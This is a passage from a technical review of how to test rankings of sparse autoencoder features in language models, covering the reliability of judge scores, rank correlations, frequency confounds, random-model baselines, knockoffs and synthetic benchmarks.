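| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation had little effect, except on fuzzing. Changing the passages made most of the scores nearly useless for ranking individual features. On simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw of passages overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as two random sets of ten would, which is 0.4 features on average when there are 250 features.

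Averages over many features were much steadier. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora. Looking only at averages would therefore miss changes in how individual features rank. Comparing explanations would miss them too, because the wording stayed similar while the scores changed.

Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature that fires only on months in leases should score differently on computer code. But the top ten features by simulation score overlapped less than expected by chance between the Pile and C4. Both consist of general text, so specialisation seems unlikely to explain the low overlap.

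Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so these figures leave out variation between judges. They also cover only one layer of each model. The results are strong evidence that a single run can be unreliable, but the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other SAEs and judges.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap among top features is less than twice chance. The second threshold seems too low. With 250 features, two lists of ten would pass if they shared about 0.8 features on average, so most of the top ten could change from one draw to the next.

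Using more passages per feature should raise the intraclass correlation (ICC). A precision of 0.80 measured on ten passages has a standard error of about 0.13. If the features' true precisions have a standard deviation of 0.10, sampling noise alone limits the ICC to about 0.38. With 100 passages per feature, the limit rises to about 0.86.

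## Testing whether the ranking agrees with the independent measure

A precision of 0.90 among the top features supports a ranking only if lower-ranked features have lower precision. To check this, a researcher needs measurements from the whole dictionary and a judge who does not know the ranks.

1. Fix the ranking. The researcher computes the score for every feature and saves the order before measuring any precision.

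2. Choose the features. A random sample of 200 from the whole dictionary shows how precision changes along the ranking. Another 50 from the top 100 show what a user of the ranking will get. Any rule that excludes features, such as a minimum number of activation spans, should apply to both samples, and the result then holds only for the features that remain.

3. Measure precision. For each feature, a judge who cannot see its rank marks 30 activation spans from text that the ranking did not use. The spans should come from different documents, because ten months from one lease provide little more information than one.

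4. Compare the precisions with the ranks, using a statistic chosen in advance.

### Agreement overall and agreement at the top

Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement over all the sampled features. The researcher orders the n features once by score and once by precision, and takes the difference dᵢ between each feature's two positions. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

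Spearman's ρ is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With 30 spans per feature there are only 31 possible precisions, so ties are common. Tied features each get the average of their positions, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of positions.

The alternative is to subtract the mean precision of randomly chosen features from the top group's mean precision. This is closer to how people use rankings, since few look beyond the first 50 or 100 features.

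The two comparisons can disagree completely. Suppose a ranking orders 16,384 features by precision, except that it puts the 50 least precise at the top. Spearman's correlation is still 0.98, because 50 features are only 0.3% of the total. If instead the top 50 are the most precise and the rest are in random order, the correlation is about 0.01, even though the ranking does what its users want.

A milder version of this disagreement occurs in practice. Delisle and Tan compared ablation importance with reproducibility, meaning how often SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same feature. The rank correlation over all features was between 0.11 and 0.19 in all ten of their models, but in seven of them the 50 most important features were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. A random sample of 200 features would probably have missed this, since more than half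 of such samples from a dictionary of 16,384 contain none of the top 50, so the design needs the extra features from the top. The researcher should leave these extra features out of the overall correlation, or give them less weight, because they would otherwise count for far more than their share of the dictionary.

### How large the errors are

If a judge accepts 24 of 30 spans, the measured precision is 0.80 with a standard error of

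√(0.80 × 0.20 / 30) ≈ 0.07

The true precision could easily be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.90, so 30 spans are too few to tell whether this feature is purer than one with a measured precision of 0.70. However, 30 spans per feature are enough to compare groups of features. If true precisions have a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between the means of 50 top features and 50 random ones has a standard error of about 0.025.

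When the ranking and the precisions are unrelated, Spearman's correlation varies around zero with a standard error of 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.07 for 200 features. A correlation between −0.14 and 0.14 could therefore easily be due to chance. With 50 features the standard error is 0.14, and even a correlation of 0.25 could be due to chance.

Noise in the measurements also makes a real correlation look smaller. To a good approximation,

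observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the score and of the measured precision. Reliability is what the intraclass correlation in the previous section estimates. If true precisions have a standard deviation of 0.10, R₂ is about 0.65 with 30 spans per feature and 0.38 with ten. A true correlation of 0.50 with a score measured without error then appears as 0.40 or 0.31.

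Firing frequency measured on millions of tokens has almost no error, at least for common features. Scores from language-model judges are much noisier. Van der Ben and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.18 for detection scores on Pythia-160M when they drew new passages. With that reliability and 30 spans per feature, a true correlation of 0.50 between detection scores and purity would appear as 0.17, so an observed correlation that low doesn't show that the two are only weakly related.

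To estimate R₂, the researcher can compute each feature's precision separately on two halves of its spans and correlate the results across features. If this correlation is r, the reliability of the full set is 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.48 between halves of 15 spans gives a reliability of 0.65 for all 30. Dividing the observed correlation between the two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities then estimates the true correlation. This enlarges the standard error by the same factor, so the evidence for a correlation is no stronger than before. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If the same judge supplies both measures, its mistakes can raise the correlation instead of lowering it.

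A researcher who can collect 6,000 judgements might use them to rate 200 features with 30 spans each or 600 features with 10 spans each. If the true correlation is 0.30, the first plan should give an observed value of 0.24, which is 3.4 standard errors above zero. The second should give 0.19, which is 4.6 standard errors above zero because the sample of features is larger. Rating more features with fewer spans each is therefore better for testing a ranking, even though the precision estimated for any single feature is then almost useless on its own. The advantage is smaller if someone has to write and check an explanation for each extra feature.

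### Removing the effect of firing frequency

Suppose that a score and precision have a correlation of 0.5, and that each has a correlation of −0.7 with firing frequency. Rare features then tend to have both high scores and high precision. The partial correlation estimates how far score and precision still agree among features that fire equally often. With s for score, p for precision and f for frequency,

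r(s, p given f) = (r_sp − r_sf × r_pf) / √((1 − r_sf²)(1 − r_pf²))

= (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51 ≈ 0.02

Almost all of the agreement disappears. The ranking would still help someone find precise features, since the correlation of 0.5 is real, but sorting the features from rarest to most frequent would work better and require no score. The 0.5 correlation is enough to support the claim that the top features are purer than most, but claiming that the score detects purity requires a partial correlation clearly above zero.

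The partial correlation fully removes the effect of frequency only if the researcher has measured frequency accurately. If the frequency measurements have a reliability of 0.8, their observed correlations with score and precision shrink to −0.63, and the partial correlation comes out at about 0.18 instead of 0.02. A feature that fires once in a million tokens fires only about ten times in a sample of ten million, so measuring the frequencies of rare features accurately requires a great deal of text.

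Each dictionary also needs its own calculation. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares how often a feature fires with whether it counts as causally important to the model, across 20 SAEs. The rank correlation was 0.24 for all the SAEs pooled, but it was 0.74 for TopK SAEs and between −0.70 and −0.10 for the other three architectures. A correction based on the pooled figure would be far too small for TopK SAEs and have the wrong sign for the others.

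Matching controls for firing frequency without assuming, as the partial correlation does, that its effect is linear. The researcher pairs each high-ranked feature with a lower-ranked one that fires about equally often, then compares precision within the pairs. Zhang and Wang matched features in the most dominant of four groups with features from the other three groups of the same SAE. The two features in a pair could differ in firing frequency by no more than a set number of percentile points. They compared the features' accuracy on a token-level test of interpretability.

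| Maximum distance | Dominant features with a partner | Remaining difference in frequency, in standard deviations | Accuracy of dominant features minus others, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 |
| 20 points | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 |
| 10 points | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 |
| 5 points | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 |

If frequency had caused the difference in accuracy, matching should have reduced it. The difference grew instead, and even under the strictest rule its 95% interval, −3.67 to −1.24, excludes zero. But that rule drops nearly half of the dominant features, presumably including many of the most frequent, which are the hardest to match. The difference of −2.45 was therefore measured on a different set of features from the −1.59. Zhang and Wang also note that matched features may still differ in kind, for example if one group contains more features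 for grammar or position in the text.

Reweighting keeps all the features. If features in some frequency band make up 20% of one dictionary and 10% of another, each feature in that band of the first dictionary counts half as much. Tian and colleagues used weights like these to check their finding that sensitivity is lower in larger dictionaries, and it held. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their tests also depend strongly on the number of active features per token, and recommend comparing SAEs at several values between 20 and 200.

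### Agreement that chance would produce

The simplest baseline is to keep the measured precisions and shuffle the ranks among the sampled features. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often chance produces a correlation at least as high as the real one. If 12 shuffles do, the p-value is (1 + 12)/(1 + 10,000), or about 0.001. The same method works for the gap between the top group and random features, and it handles ties without special formulas.

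Shuffling can also control for a confounder. In the frequency example, the researcher would shuffle ranks only among features within the same narrow frequency band. The shuffled correlations would then average about 0.49, so the observed 0.5 would be little higher than frequency alone would produce.

A shuffle keeps the same features, so it cannot show how much of the precision itself is due to learning. A researcher can test this by replacing the learned dictionary with random directions. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, did this for a system that predicts the outcomes of clinical trials from SAE features. The SAE has 65,536 features and reads one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shen compared it with an equally large set of random directions and with the layer's 4,096 neurons, keeping only the few strongest activations on each token in all three cases.

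A classifier that predicts trial completion selected features from each set. One language model named each selected feature using passages that activated it and passages that did not. A second model, given only the name, tried to identify which of 20 new passages activated the feature. A name passed if the correlation between the second model's choices and the correct answers was at least 0.7. The activating passages were the strongest ones in the standard test and ranged from weak to strong in the harder test.

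| Set of features | Names passing the standard test | Names passing the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

Random directions can pass because a model gives similar activation vectors to similar texts. A direction that happens to point towards one group of texts will be most active on that group, even without training. The SAE's advantage over random directions is a little more than twofold in the standard test and about sixfold in the harder test. Testing only on strong activations therefore helps random directions more than it helps SAE features.

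Shen also used labels from medical experts, who had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, in the entry criteria of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single feature on half of the trials and computed its F1 on the other half, scoring whole trials rather than spans. SAE features exceeded an F1 of 0.5 for 58 attributes, random directions for 19 and neurons for 5. A search through 65,536 random directions can therefore find some useful ones without any learning. These scores are not flukes of selection, because they come from trials that were not used to choose the directions. Some random directions do separate the trials that mention pregnancy from the rest, though not very well.

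Partly random SAEs are a stricter comparison than random directions, because the rest of the SAE can adapt to the random part. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs whose encoder or decoder was frozen at its random starting values. When a classifier used the five best features for a concept, these SAEs were only 3–8% behind fully trained ones. A good result on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions.

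### SAEs trained on random language models

Another test is to randomise the language model and train the SAE as usual. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the original embeddings, while others had random ones. As a control, they ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features per SAE and scored them by fuzzing.

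Trained and random models had similar scores, especially among the larger models, while the noise control scored near chance. Among small models such as Pythia-70M, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that interpretability scores separate trained one-layer models from random ones.

The example features suggest why the random models do well. One is active on "small", another on "tasks" and another on "papers". A random network computes nothing useful, but it still gives the same word similar vectors in different sentences, and an SAE can pick out these vectors. Such features are easy to explain correctly. They may also have a precision of 1.00, and that figure would be accurate, because a feature can fire only on "papers" even if the model has learned nothing.

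What the comparison undermines is the step from purity to the claim that a feature reveals something the model has learned. Heap and colleagues propose checking how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is token v's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of zero. One that is equally active on the names of all twelve months has an entropy of 3.6 bits. In random models, features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. Trained models had some features with both high entropy and good explanations, and their average entropy rose in later layers.

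A ranking that favours single-word features will easily pass a precision test, so it makes sense to repeat the test on features above some level of entropy. Heap and colleagues accept that entropy is only a rough guide, because a muddled feature also activates on many different tokens. They also don't rule out that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. Their results are averages over samples of features from one family of models, and don't show whether a particular ranking would put the same kinds of features at the top for trained and random models.

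### Explanations from the wrong feature

The researcher measures how much a vague explanation inflates precision by swapping explanations between features and having the judge mark the same spans again. If "words found in formal documents" fits 75% of the spans of other features, a precision of 0.80 under that explanation is only 0.05 above its baseline of 0.75. If "names of months" fits 1% of them, the same precision is 0.79 above its baseline.

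Shen found that one common measure fails this check for some kinds of features. A language model wrote passages from each feature's name, and a passage counted as a success if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on a set of examples. When Shen used passages written for a different feature's name, 36–66% still counted as successes for neurons and random directions, because these are active on almost any text, compared with 2–4% for SAE features. An unadjusted score would have made neurons and random directions look far better than they were.

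Shen's main comparison instead used the AUROC between passages written for a feature's own name and passages written for all the other names, so a feature gets no credit for being active on every text. The averages were surprisingly close, at 0.76 for SAE features, 0.71 for random directions and 0.68 for neurons. The names all come from clinical trials and many overlap, which makes the test harder than one with a random mix of subjects. Likewise, a strict swap for the month feature would replace its explanation with a related one, such as "days of the week", rather than "chemical formulas".

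### False discoveries among thousands of features

Researchers need to correct for multiple tests when they list individual features as genuine, but not when they test one ranking with one statistic. If all 16,384 features in a dictionary are irrelevant to a concept and each is tested at a 5% false positive rate, about 820 of them will still pass.

For Shen's main vocabulary of named features, one language model proposed two names for each of 11,082 features, and another used each name to try to pick out the six activating passages among twelve. A feature passed if its better name led to no errors, one error, or two errors of the same kind. A judge tossing a coin for each passage would do this well in 43 of 4,096 cases, or about 1% of the time. With two attempts per feature, about 230 features could pass even if every name were wrong. In fact 1,772 passed, so luck cannot explain most of them,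 but it may well explain a hundred or more.

Knockoffs are a way to control such errors. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies them to features of Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For every feature, the method generates a fake copy, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from all the features and all the fakes together. If βⱼ is the weight that the classifier gives to feature j and β̃ⱼ the weight of its fake, the feature's statistic is

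Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

For an irrelevant feature, the real and fake versions are interchangeable, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t thus estimates how many irrelevant ones have W above t. To limit false discoveries to a share q, the method selects all features with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

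With q set to 0.10, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of 512 features passed. At most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or less, because the ratio had to stay below 0.10.

The guarantee is that false discoveries make up at most 10% on average over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these particular 129 could be false, although the paper at one point implies otherwise. The guarantee also depends on how well the fake features imitate real ones. The paper draws the fakes from a normal distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero, whereas SAE features are inactive on many inputs. The classifier may therefore distinguish real features from fakes for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

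The paper also reports that the mean W of the selected features is 5.4 times the mean absolute W of the rejected ones, and presents this as evidence of a clear separation. But the features were selected by W, so a gap was certain. Taking the top quarter of 512 values from a single normal distribution centred on zero would already give a ratio of about 2.

Knockoffs here test whether a feature is associated with the labels given the other features, not whether it is pure. This is the more serious limit for a ranking of pure features. An impure feature that fires on both "delightful" and "refund" could pass, and a pure feature for praise could fail if the dictionary contains a near-copy of it. The paper also kept only the 512 features with the highest mean activation out of 32,768, because the method needs more sentences than features. That choice did not use the labels, so it creates no false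 discoveries, but it leaves out 98% of the dictionary and nearly all the rare features.

### Synthetic data with known features

In real language models, nobody knows the full list of features that an SAE should find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by generating artificial activation vectors from features that they define themselves. Their standard dataset has 16,384 true features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation vector is a sum like the one an SAE's decoder computes:

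a = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄

Here dᵢ is the direction of true feature i and cᵢ is its strength, which is zero unless the feature fires. On average 34 features fire at once. The most common features fire with probability about 0.4 and the rarest with probability 0.0005. 10,880 of the features are arranged in 128 trees to resemble related concepts such as "animal" and "dog". A child feature can fire only if its parent fires, and two children of the same parent never fire together. Weaker correlations link other features.

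Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 features on this data, fewer than the number of true features, because they expect SAEs trained on real models to have too few features as well. They match each SAE feature to the true feature whose direction is closest to its decoder vector. Then they count how often the two fire together over many samples and compute precision, recall and F1. Any activation above zero counts as firing. The match depends only on directions, so it does not use the firing data that determines the scores.

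The best type of SAE, the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of its dictionary to work on their own, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features reached an F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968, so the information was present in the activation vectors. Allowing more active features per sample raised the SAEs' recall but lowered their precision. Making the true features vary more in strength lowered F1 for every SAE, because weak firings are hard to distinguish from the overlap between other features' directions. An SAE can therefore have low precision among weak activations even when every concept has its own clean direction.

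Choosing SAEs by an indirect score, such as reconstruction accuracy, can mislead. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active features one after another, had the most accurate reconstructions but poor F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the true features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstructions improved while their F1 fell.

The same data could test rankings within a dictionary. A researcher would rank the 4,096 SAE features by firing frequency, mean activation or dominance, and correlate the ranks with the features' precision against the true features. This needs no judge, and if the ranks and precision were unrelated, the standard error of the correlation would be only 0.016. The data couldn't test scores that depend on reading text, or ablation importance, because there is no language model whose predictions could get worse.

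It is uncertain how well such results carry over to language models. The synthetic data reproduces several patterns known from real models, including the strong results of Matryoshka SAEs on tests of concepts and the trade-off between precision and recall. But these are patterns among types of SAE, and a ranking of features inside one SAE could depend on details lost in averages. Each feature in the synthetic data is also a single direction, which may not be true of all concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, or how strongly they should correlate and overlap. They present the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails when its assumptions hold by design is unlikely to work on a real model.

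Their precision and recall also count samples rather than spans. The samples are independent, so there are no neighbouring tokens to join into spans. A feature that accurately detects "March" but tends to fire one token late would not show this fault on such data.

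## What independent checks found about high-ranked features

Three studies from 2026 tested rankings of real SAE features against evidence that the ranking scores did not use. Delisle and Tan ranked features by ablation importance and checked whether the top ones reappeared when they retrained the SAE. Zhang and Wang ranked features by dominance and tested how well a language model could explain them. Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's d on reasoning texts and searched for counterexamples. The top features did badly on all three checks, though by a small margin for dominance. None of the checks on language models measured span precision, so a feature that failed one of them could still be pure.

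### Important features that did not reappear

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different dictionaries. If a feature reflects something in the language model, it should appear in most runs. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs repeatedly on each of ten language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They counted a feature as matched if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder vector from another run. This check is independent of ablation importance, which they computed within a single run.

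In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 features chosen at random.

The cause is a single direction in the space of activation vectors. A few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous values in a few dimensions. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models lies along one direction, the first principal component, written v here. A TopK SAE can rebuild a signal of size a along v with one feature that points along v. It can also use two features with the decoder vectors

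d₁ = 0.2v + 0.98u

d₂ = 0.2v − 0.98u

where u is any direction at right angles to v. If both features have an activation of 2.5a, their parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly av.

Removing one of these two features leaves an error of 2.5a, while removing both leaves an error of a. Each feature therefore looks more important on its own than the two do together, although neither represents anything about u. Another run may use a different direction in place of u. The cosine similarity between the two runs' vectors can then be as low as 0.04, so the features have no match.

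Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many exact solutions of this kind exist, and call the features in them tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of the tiles had a match in another run. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the v-aligned features' contributions outside v largely cancelled. Their squared lengths added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. For random sets of features, this ratio was about 1.

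Removing only the part of a top feature outside v caused most of the damage that removing the whole feature did. This evidence is less convincing because ordinary features, whose vectors lie almost entirely outside v, would give the same result. The same result also appeared in the Gemma models, where the top features are mostly ordinary.

A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so its training does not favour using one feature over two. A penalty on the sum of activations would favour the single feature, which needs a total activation of a instead of 5a. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error barely changed. In standard SAEs, which always have such a penalty, the share was between 95% and 100%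 in all eight models they tested. The problem therefore comes from combining an importance ranking, a dominant direction and certain types of SAE.

However, with the added penalty, features partly aligned with v still made up 73% of GPT-2's top 50, down from 94%. The runs now agreed on these features, so a ranking can be reproducible and still be full of features that nobody would want to study.

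### Where the ranking fails and how to correct it

The tiles affect only the top of the list. In GPT-2, 6% of the top 50 features had a match, compared with 46% of the top 150, 60% of the top 300 and 47% of all features. Below the tiles, more important features tend to be more reproducible, which explains the weak positive rank correlation over all features.

In the two Gemma models, where v accounts for less of the variance, the top 50 features were much more reproducible than the rest of the dictionary, but this result depends on the measure of importance. With a score that multiplies each activation by the gradient of the loss, only 46% of the top 50 in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Gemma-2-9B had a match, compared with 58% of all features in both models. Removing v before training raised the top-50 figures only to 63% and 47%, so v cannot fully explain the low match rates under that score.

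Delisle and Tan propose two corrections. The more thorough one, which they call bypass, removes the component along v from the activation vectors before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. For an existing SAE, they instead exclude from the ranking every feature whose decoder vector has a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 with v. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features. The table gives the percentage of features with a match in another run.

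| Model | Variance along v | All features | Top 50 | Top 50 after exclusion | Top 50 with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 6% | 78% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 40% | 91% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 95% |

Exclusion works about as well as bypass and requires no retraining, so it seems the better choice for anyone ranking features in a published SAE. With exclusion, the average damage from removing a top-50 feature in GPT-2 falls from 0.097 to 0.013, which suggests that most of the original damage came from broken cancellation.

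An even simpler correction for GPT-2 is to leave the first token of each text out of the importance calculation. In a separate test with ten runs, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a match from 6% to 70%. It would probably help less in Qwen-2.5-7B, where v still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without first tokens.

None of these corrections made the dictionary as a whole much more reproducible. With bypass, 44% to 68% of all features had a match, so a large share of each dictionary still depended on the run.

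### Reproducibility and interpretability

A feature can be reproducible without being pure. If every run learns a feature that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, perhaps because the language model represents them similarly, that feature will have a match in every run. A feature that fires only on months, however, may have no match because another run divides the months among three features.

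Delisle and Tan also tested interpretability directly, using one SAE of each type for each of eight models. They took the 100 most important features and 100 random ones. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature from passages that activated it, and another used the explanation to predict which new passages would activate it. The table shows the average AUROC when Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations and Mistral-Small-24B made the predictions.

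| Model | Top 100, standard | Random 100, standard | Top 100, bypass | Random 100, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the explanations of the most important features were nearly useless, and bypass helped a lot. But the size of the improvement depends on the two language models used. When those two models swapped roles, GPT-2's top features scored 0.67 before bypass and 0.72 after.

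Reproducibility and interpretability diverged most clearly in Llama-3.1-8B. Bypass more than doubled the share of the top 50 features that had a match in another run, but it made the top 100 less interpretable. In the standard SAE, 62 tiles fire almost exclusively on the marker at the beginning of each text, and only 3% of them have a match in another run. "The beginning of the text" is an easy explanation to write and to use, which may be why the standard SAE's top features scored so well on interpretability.

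After bypass, the most important features were still no easier to explain than random ones. Delisle and Tan ran a harder version of the test, in which the passages that did not activate the feature activated a similar one. In all eight models, the top 100 features with bypass scored between 0.03 and 0.11 lower than the random 100, whichever language model wrote the explanations. The two groups may differ in firing frequency, since importance favours features that fire often. Until someone matches the groups on frequency, the safest reading is that bypass makes important features reproducible, but importance still does not indicate that a feature is interpretable.

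### How DAME tests dominant features

Zhang and Wang designed their four-step test, called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), to compare features that contribute different amounts to the total activation.

1. Compute every feature's average dominance. Drop features that fire in fewer than 80 of the sampled passages, divide the rest into quarters by dominance and choose 20 features from each quarter.

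2. Give a language model the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly, and have it explain the feature in at most 15 words. The model sees which token had the highest activation in each passage, but not the size of any activation.

3. From the other passages, form groups of 20 with high, middle and low activation.

4. Give the model the explanation and one passage from each group, and have it put the three in order of activation. The feature's score is the share of 20 such questions in which the whole order is correct.

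A random order is right one time in six, or 17%. A judge that always recognises the passage with the lowest activation and guesses the order of the other two would score 50%.

Zhang and Wang ran the test on more than 600 SAEs, with Mistral-7B as both explainer and judge. Features in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. The gap was largest in BatchTopK SAEs, at 5.9 percentage points, and was 5.1 points in TopK SAEs. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the dominant features scored slightly higher than the rest, but the difference was not significant.

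The overall gap is small. Its p-value is below one in ten million, but the calculation treats SAEs as independent even though many come from the same layer of the same language model. The finding also concerns the whole dominant quarter of the dictionary, which is much more than most users of a ranking would look at. If a dictionary has 16,384 features and all of them pass the filter, only about one sample in five from that quarter will include any of the top 50 features. The test could therefore miss a failure limited to the top 50, like the one in GPT-2's importance ranking.

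The gap persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations for 28 SAEs. It also persisted across every combination of two explainers and two judges in a test on six SAEs, so it does not depend on Mistral-7B judging its own explanations. They also evaluated public SAEs for models with up to 32 billion parameters, but note that these SAEs cover few layers and few SAE types.

### What a DAME score measures

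A DAME score reflects how well a short explanation predicts how strongly a feature activates, which is different from purity. The explanation "mentions of Socrates or of Los Angeles" has only seven words, so an impure feature could score well despite the 15-word limit. A pure feature that activated equally on every month would score poorly, because no explanation could determine whether "March" or "April" should rank higher. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that predicting a feature's behaviour does not establish how many concepts the feature represents.

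They also tested whether DAME could distinguish a correct explanation from one that reversed the high and middle activations. DAME ranked the correct explanation higher for all 80 of their artificial features, while tests based on yes-or-no questions did so for at most 22. But the reversal didn't change which inputs activated the feature, so the yes-or-no tests had no difference to detect. The result shows that DAME is sensitive to activation strength, but not that it is better at detecting a mixture of concepts.

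The choice of passages may also put frequent features at a disadvantage. Zhang and Wang set aside the 20 strongest passages for the explanation, and describe the high group as the next 20 and the middle group as the 20 after that. For a feature that fires in 10,000 passages, both groups come from the strongest 1%, so they are harder to tell apart than for a feature that fires in 100. Dominant features tend to fire often, so this could produce a gap even if they were as interpretable as other features. However, the gap persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features with similar firing frequencies, so the choice of passages is unlikely to be the main cause.

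### Dominance on synthetic data

Zhang and Wang's synthetic experiments avoid these problems because they need no explanations or language-model judges. Zhang and Wang generated activation vectors from 128 known concepts and trained 105 SAEs on these vectors. For every feature, they computed its correlation with each concept and subtracted the second-highest correlation from the highest. This difference is large for a feature that responds to one concept and near zero for one that responds equally to two.

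In 71 of the 105 SAEs, the most dominant quarter had significantly smaller differences than the rest. At the 5% significance level used, chance alone would produce about five such results. This is strong evidence that dominance and impurity can be associated even when no judge is involved. It does not show how often this happens in language models, where the concepts may be related in other ways.

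Another experiment, with 210 SAEs, measured how much of each feature's firing on new data fell within a single concept, corrected for how common the concept was. This measure is close to precision, because a feature isn't penalized for missing some examples of the concept. Dominant features again did worse overall.

All 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed a significant deficit on synthetic data, although JumpReLU SAEs had shown none on language models. Zhang and Wang think this is because their JumpReLU SAEs for language models had too many active features, with a median of about half the number of dimensions in the layer. If so, dominance is a worse guide to purity in sparse SAEs than the overall figures for language models suggest.

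Measures of a whole SAE can't replace these comparisons between features. Across 246 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between how well an SAE preserved the language model's predictions and its automated interpretability score. Among SAEs with about 4,000 features, the correlation was −0.88. Choosing an SAE because it preserves predictions well would often mean choosing one with less interpretable features. But each SAE is a single data point in these correlations, so they don't show which of its features are best.

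### Dominant features with similar decoder vectors

Zhang and Wang also found more redundancy among dominant features. They counted two features as redundant if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a feature in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. In standard SAEs, 26% of the ten most dominant features had a redundant partner within the dominant quarter.

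Redundant features don't always fire on the same tokens. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose" have decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.74. On the same text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for this pattern, in which two features add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction but in different contexts. Of the pairs with similar decoder vectors that they examined, 21.5% fired mostly in different places.

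Sharding may be useful to someone who wants to know which contexts the SAE distinguishes, but anyone measuring how much a general property contributes to the model's output will underestimate the contribution if they look at only one of the two features. Zhang and Wang recommend that researchers test interpretability separately at different levels of dominance, and check the most dominant features for similar decoder vectors, before using an SAE to explain a model's behaviour.

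### Counterexamples to reasoning features

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It should activate reliably on text that contains reasoning and much less on other text. It should stay inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. It should remain active on paraphrases of the reasoning. A high Cohen's d is evidence only for the first condition.

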